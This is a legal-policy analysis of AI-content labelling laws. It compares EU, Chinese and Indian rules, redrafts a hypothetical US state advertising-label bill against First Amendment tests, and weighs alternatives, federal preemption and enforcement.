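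EU law differs most from US law in its treatment of publishers. The EU makes both the sponsor and the publisher of a political advertisement responsible for its label. A US appeals court protected newspapers from comparable duties in Maryland, partly because websites could avoid those duties by refusing political advertising. Google and Meta have done this on a larger scale in the EU, where they stopped accepting political advertisements before the main rules took effect, complaining that the rules were unworkable. A challenger could use their withdrawal as evidence that the regulation is disproportionate, since a duty meant to inform voters has removed some political messages from places where voters would have seen them. Article 50 carries less of this risk because it does not make platforms responsible for labelling what others post.

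### Broader mandates in China and India

China and India require visible labels from more people than the EU does. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services whose output could confuse the public must add both visible and hidden labels, and a national standard requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5 per cent of the length of its shortest side. Users must declare AI-made content they post, and platforms must check files for hidden marks and label even content they only suspect is AI-made. India's rules, as amended from 20 February 2026, apply to realistic audio and visual content but not to text. AI services must label such content prominently and embed permanent provenance data, while large social media platforms must ask users to declare it, check their answers with technical tools and display a label.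 The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label fill at least 10 per cent of the picture. Both countries can require a visible label on a private person's AI-made holiday video, for which Article 50 requires only a hidden mark. A US state that copied the platform duties would have to defend making companies describe other people's speech on the basis of detectors that are sometimes wrong.

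## Drafting a labelling rule that can be enforced

Suppose that a legislator in a US state introduces a bill of one sentence:

> Anyone who publishes content made with artificial intelligence must label it prominently.

The bill applies the same rule to a hotel's fake picture of a sea view, the Babylon Bee's satire and a parent's picture of a dragon. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to most of what the bill covers and block the bill. The legislator can make it much easier to defend, but nearly every change leaves some AI-made content without a label.

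### Redrafting the bill

#### Who must label

> **Section 1.** This act applies to a business that advertises goods or services to customers in this state, and to an agency that makes the advertisement, if the business or agency knows that the advertisement contains material described in section 2 or deliberately avoids finding out.

"Anyone" includes satirists, artists and private users, whose speech has full First Amendment protection. An advertisement for a hotel room is commercial speech even under the narrowest definition, so this change lets courts apply the more lenient tests. The knowledge requirement protects a shop that buys a stock photograph without realising that AI made it. The words about avoidance stop a company from telling its agency to keep quiet about its methods.

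Of all the changes in the redraft, this one gives up the most. The act no longer covers fake footage of disasters, hoaxes about private people or deepfakes of candidates, which are the reason many legislators want a labelling law. To cover paid political advertisements, the legislature would have to write a separate duty and support it with separate evidence.

#### Which content

> **Section 2.** The act covers an image, video or sound recording that someone created or changed with generative AI, if a reasonable customer would take it for a genuine record of the goods or services, of the results of using them, or of a person giving an opinion of them.

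The original wording is vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it requires and must not let officials enforce it however they please. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws about speech, because people who can't tell what a law covers may say less than it allows. The phrase "made with artificial intelligence" might cover a photograph that a phone sharpened automatically, or a slogan that a word processor helped to finish.

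The phrase "reasonable customer" also leaves room for argument, but advertisers already follow a similar standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. Section 2 also ties the label to a decision customers are making, which makes it easier to show that the label serves the state's interest.

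The act now leaves out cartoons, written text and the synthetic pedestrian in the background of a car advertisement. It does little for actors who lose work to AI. California's Senate Bill 1050 instead requires a disclosure whenever an advertisement "prominently includes" a synthetic performer, whether or not the performer vouches for the product (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). This rule would put labels on more advertisements, but the state would find it harder to explain what buyers learn from them, and advertisers would have to guess what "prominently" means.

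#### Exact words

> **Section 3.** The label must read "AI-generated" if AI created the material, or "Altered with AI" if AI changed it. The business may instead describe accurately what AI did, and may add an explanation.

The original bill did not specify the label's wording, so an official could have demanded "fake" or "manipulated". Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to require facts rather than judgments and not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Branum's example of a rule to avoid is one requiring AI developers to state in their terms of service that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. Requiring a warning that AI-made pictures harm society would have the same problem.

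The state gives up the word "manipulated", which reduced belief more than "AI-generated" did in one large experiment. It also gives up uniformity, so customers will see many different descriptions and may take longer to learn to recognise them. The state will also have to judge whether each description is accurate.

#### Size and placement

> **Section 4.** The label must be legible, next to or inside the image, and visible without a click. In a video, it must stay on screen as long as the material does. In a sound recording, one spoken notice at the start is enough. A written label as large as the text describing the product complies with this section.

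The last sentence is a safe harbour, meaning that a business that follows it is guaranteed to comply. A business can use a smaller label if it is willing to argue that people can read it. Because section 4 does not reserve a fixed share of the advertisement for the label, the state avoids the trouble San Francisco had justifying the size of its soda warning. The drawback is that some customers will overlook the label.

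#### Exceptions

> **Section 5.** The act does not apply to:
> (a) edits that would not change what a reasonable customer concludes about the goods or services;
> (b) advertisements for films, books, games, music and similar works, if the same material appears in the work; or
> (c) publishers and platforms that only carry the advertisement.

The first exception lets a photographer remove a dust spot without adding a label. The second exempts promotions closely connected with fully protected works. The third avoids the objections newspapers raised against Maryland's advertising law, and most disputes over Section 230. But it also means that platforms, which may be best placed to find unlabelled advertisements, have no duty to look for them.

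A challenger can use any exception to argue that the state isn't serious about its purpose, so each exception needs a reason connected with that purpose. An exemption for small businesses would be harder to justify, because a small hotel can mislead a guest as easily as a large chain can. Branum suggests that lawmakers consider how a burden differs with company size, to avoid harming competition, but a short label costs little, and the state could give small businesses a free template instead of an exemption.

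#### Findings of fact

> **Section 6.** The legislature finds that, in a test of customers in this state, [number] per cent mistook AI-made pictures of products and hotel rooms for photographs, and that the labels in section 3 corrected this mistake for [number] per cent of them.

The numbers have to come from a real study, which would supply the proof that intermediate scrutiny requires and the one-sentence bill lacks. Findings also put the state's purpose on record before a challenger describes it differently, as xAI did when it argued that California's training-data law was really aimed at bias in the data.

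A study takes time, and its results might help the law's challengers. If it shows that the label corrects few people's mistakes, the legislature should change the wording or drop the bill. Findings also commit the state's lawyers to a purpose, so once they have told a court that the act protects customers, they will struggle to defend it as a way to protect actors.

#### Penalties

> **Section 7.** Only the attorney general may enforce this act. A business that corrects its first violation within 14 days of a notice owes no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is up to $1,000 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one. All the material in one advertising campaign counts as one violation, however long the campaign runs. A label does not excuse an advertisement that is false or misleading in other respects.

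The method of counting violations matters more than the dollar amount set for each one. Suppose a hotel chain leaves 200 AI-generated pictures unlabelled on its website for 30 days. If each picture counts as a separate violation each day, a penalty of $5,000 per violation comes to $30 million. Under section 7, the chain would owe nothing if it corrected the pictures in time, and at most $1,000 if it did not.

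The threat of a $30 million penalty can discourage lawful speech. A cautious company might drop a harmless picture, or label every picture it publishes, rather than risk an honest mistake about what a reasonable customer would think. The penalty could also violate the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

The 14-day period applies only once because a hotel could otherwise run a two-week sale with unlabelled pictures, remove them when it ended and never pay. Without the last sentence of section 7, the hotel might also argue that labelling a picture "AI-generated" allows it to show a sea view that its guests won't have.

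#### Severability

> **Section 8.** If a court holds one section of this act, or one application of it, invalid, the rest remains in force.

This clause is most useful if the legislature adds the duty for political advertisements. That duty should have its own definitions, findings and penalties, so that the rule for hotels stays in force if a court strikes down the rule for campaigns. Severability has limits, though. Judge Mendez refused to save the label requirement in California's election deepfake law by removing only the rule on text size.

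The redrafted act would probably pass Zauderer review, and with good findings it would have a reasonable chance under intermediate scrutiny. But false advertising law already forbids the worst of what the act covers. The act mainly adds a label to pictures that are accurate or roughly accurate but not photographs, such as an AI rendering of a hotel room that is still being renovated. A guest who sees the label can ask for a real photograph. A legislature might reasonably consider whether it could achieve this modest benefit without compelling speech.

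### Alternatives that compel less speech

#### Fraud and impersonation law

Fraud laws apply even to criminals who would never obey a labelling rule, whatever software they use, and do not restrict satirists or honest advertisers. States can update such laws without requiring a label. According to Tobey and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 1111, which Governor Newsom had not signed or vetoed by mid-September 2026, would add digital replicas to two laws that restrict unauthorised impersonation of real people in advertising and other contexts.

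States can also use general consumer protection law against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it deceived the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe. They did not need an AI labelling law to bring that claim. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* treats the suits as a sign that states are now willing to act quickly against AI developers.

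The weakness of these laws is that they usually apply only after the harm has occurred. Someone has to identify the person responsible and prove the deception, and often the intent behind it. The laws also do little about a picture that misleads people when nobody has said anything false about it.

#### Bans on false claims of authenticity

A state could prohibit businesses from calling an AI-made picture a "real photo" or attaching provenance data that wrongly names a camera as its source. The ban would not compel anyone to speak, and the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. The ban would also make honest claims of authenticity more valuable. If AI-made pictures come to outnumber photographs, labelling the photographs may be easier than labelling the AI-made pictures.

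A deceiver can avoid the ban by making no claim. Outside advertising, *United States v. Alvarez* would also limit the ban, because it prevents the state from punishing a lie merely for being false. A bystander who films a police officer hitting a man may have a camera that doesn't record provenance data, so viewers might distrust the genuine video.

#### Reporting to a regulator

Reports leave the advertisement or artwork untouched, and the state could use them to learn how often marks fail. Courts also review some reporting requirements very leniently. Branum argues that a government needs only a rational connection to a legitimate interest when it requires a report on conduct that it already regulates for reasons unrelated to speech. One of her examples is a requirement that an AI developer document its use of renewable energy in its data centres. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court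 made a university give its records of tenure discussions to an agency that investigates discrimination.

How leniently courts review a reporting requirement depends on the subject of the report. Branum calls reports on how a company moderates content or prevents its AI from producing misinformation "speech about speech", and expects courts to review those much more strictly. A report on how many files an image generator marked is more technical, but it still concerns output that may be expression. The greater weakness is practical, because a report in a government office does not help a traveller looking at a picture of a hotel.

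#### Public procurement

A state has the most freedom when it decides what to publish or buy itself. It can label the AI-made pictures in its own tourism campaign, and it can refuse to buy an image generator that doesn't add a hidden mark. A company that builds the mark for government customers may well include it for its other customers too.

A labelling condition in a state contract has to be limited to work done under that contract. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A state could therefore require labels on the pictures an advertising agency makes for it, but not on everything the agency makes for other clients. Such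 a condition would miss most misleading pictures, which have nothing to do with state contracts.

#### Voluntary provenance standards

An industry standard such as Content Credentials works across borders, and engineers can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It does not compel speech if the state does not coerce companies into using it. But people who want to deceive don't take part, and the audits of social media showed that even companies that support the standard apply it unevenly.

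These alternatives mostly miss established businesses that would not lie about a picture but have no commercial reason to mention AI. The redrafted act is most useful for this group. It does least about anonymous fraud, which ordinary criminal law handles better.

### Interstate commerce and federal preemption

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. This rule is called the dormant commerce clause.

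An online advertisement usually reaches every state, so a company may design its pictures to satisfy the strictest state's law. That effect alone does not invalidate the law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

The redrafted act treats local and outside businesses alike and covers only advertisements to customers in the state. Section 3 also helps by letting companies choose their wording, so a company can use one accurate label across the country. If two states required different words in the same place, a challenger would have a much stronger complaint. Existing laws already differ in coverage. California's bill on synthetic performers, unlike New York's law, applies to audio-only advertisements.

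Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find an implied conflict, for example because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs a federal purpose. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, points out that an executive order does not preempt state law by itself.

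#### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and instructs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order doesn't define "deployers", so the term might cover a hotel that uses an image generator.

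The list was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but Commerce does not appear to have published it. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. In March NTIA, the agency in charge of that money, delayed its guidance on how states may spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). A labelling law could therefore cost a state federal funding even if courts would uphold the law.

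**Federal Communications Commission (FCC).** The order directs the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chair, Brendan Carr, said the next day that the agency would open one (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But the FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the publication of Commerce's list, and the proceeding does not appear to have begun.

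The FCC's authority is also in doubt. The agency had already asked for comments on state AI rules that might slow the building of telecommunications networks. State attorneys general replied that its power over barriers to telecommunications does not extend to state oversight of decisions made by software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The same objection applies to a label on a hotel advertisement, which has even less to do with building networks.

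In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC argues that a company may deceive customers if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect, and that federal law may preempt a state law requiring such deception. Comments closed on 31 July, according to the official record. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

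An accurate AI label should be fairly safe under this theory, because it adds a true statement without changing the picture. A label that wrongly described a real photograph as AI-generated would be riskier. The FTC treats prominent, truthful disclosure as a way for companies to avoid liability. Arnold & Porter suggest that state transparency laws can arguably coexist with the FTC's approach, and a group of State Attorneys General (2026) criticised the statement for implying that state and federal AI rules are incompatible. The FTC's proposal could also face First Amendment objections, since companies may argue that it pressures them to describe their systems' aims in the government's terms.

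The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged any state's rule on labelling AI content. The attorney general set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on 9 January 2026, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI's claims include compelled speech, vagueness, burdens on interstate commerce and violation of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department based its own claim on equal protection, not on compelled speech. Colorado has since revised the law.

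The White House has said it will not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). This gives states a political as well as a legal reason to write their labelling laws as consumer protection measures. The assurance does not bind courts or later administrations.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the preemption question but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But in December, Transformer reported that none of the three leading proposals on advanced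 AI, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

Those proposals concern the safety of powerful AI systems more than labels on pictures. The COPIED Act, which a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced in April 2025, addresses labelling more directly. It would have a federal agency develop standards for watermarks and provenance data, and would ban removing that data in some circumstances. In the House, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct the FTC to set disclosure rules for training data, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Neither bill appears to have become law, and each will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

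A federal labelling law could preempt differing state rules, but it would face the same First Amendment tests. Enacting a blanket labelling rule nationally would not make it constitutional.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

#### Finding a violation

The label exists because customers cannot tell an AI-made picture from a photograph, so they are unlikely to notice when it is missing. Many complaints will come from guests who arrive at the hotel and find that the room doesn't match the picture. Competitors and former employees may know more. The best evidence is usually in the advertiser's records, such as agency invoices, image-generator prompts and earlier versions of the picture. An attorney general with the power to demand those records can often prove both that AI made the picture and that the business knew.

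Hidden marks can make visible labels easier to enforce. If an investigator uploads the hotel's picture to a provider's verification tool and finds a mark, the hotel will have difficulty claiming that a photographer took the picture. A missing mark, however, proves very little about whether the picture was AI-generated.

#### Open-weight and foreign systems

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private computer and remove the code that adds a mark. California's rules on licensees cannot do much about a copy that no one knows has been altered. The redrafted act avoids part of this problem because it binds the advertiser, whatever software they used. A hotel in the state has to label a picture from a modified open-weight model just as it would one from a commercial service.

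The act is harder to enforce against foreign sellers. A fake shop abroad that advertises to people in the state breaks the law, but the attorney general may never learn who runs it or collect a penalty. Fraud law has the same problem. The state could ask a platform to remove the advertisement, but the act puts no duty on platforms, and extending its duties to them would bring back the First Amendment and Section 230 objections that the exception avoids.

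#### Private lawsuits or a public agency

If private people could sue, the state would have many more investigators at no cost to the budget. Customers who lost money would also have a direct remedy. But lawyers could search for missing labels and demand settlements from businesses whose advertisements harmed no one. In federal court, a person who merely saw an unlabelled picture might not have a concrete enough injury to sue.

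Private enforcement can also make a law harder to challenge in advance, because a speaker may have no official to sue. *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on a Texas abortion law that relied on private lawsuits, showed how difficult such a challenge can be. A speaker who can't challenge the law in advance has to stay silent or risk a lawsuit from a stranger.

An agency can publish examples of acceptable labels, warn a business before penalising it and drop trivial cases. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce state AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). However, an agency may lack the staff to look for violations, or may choose its targets for political reasons. Agency enforcement is the better choice for the redrafted act,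 because customers who suffer real losses can usually still sue under existing consumer protection law.

#### Penalties that are too small

Section 7 avoids ruinous fines, but it might not deter a large company. If the state catches one in 20 repeat violations, a maximum penalty of $5,000 has an expected cost of $250. A hotel chain that expects the label to cost it more than $250 in bookings then has a financial reason to leave it off.

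The legislature could address this by raising the maximum fine for deliberate repeat violations to, say, $100,000 per campaign. The expected cost would rise to $5,000, while an honest first mistake would still cost at most $1,000. Better detection would also raise the expected cost, without a higher fine. If the state caught one violation in four, the expected cost under the original $5,000 maximum would be $1,250.
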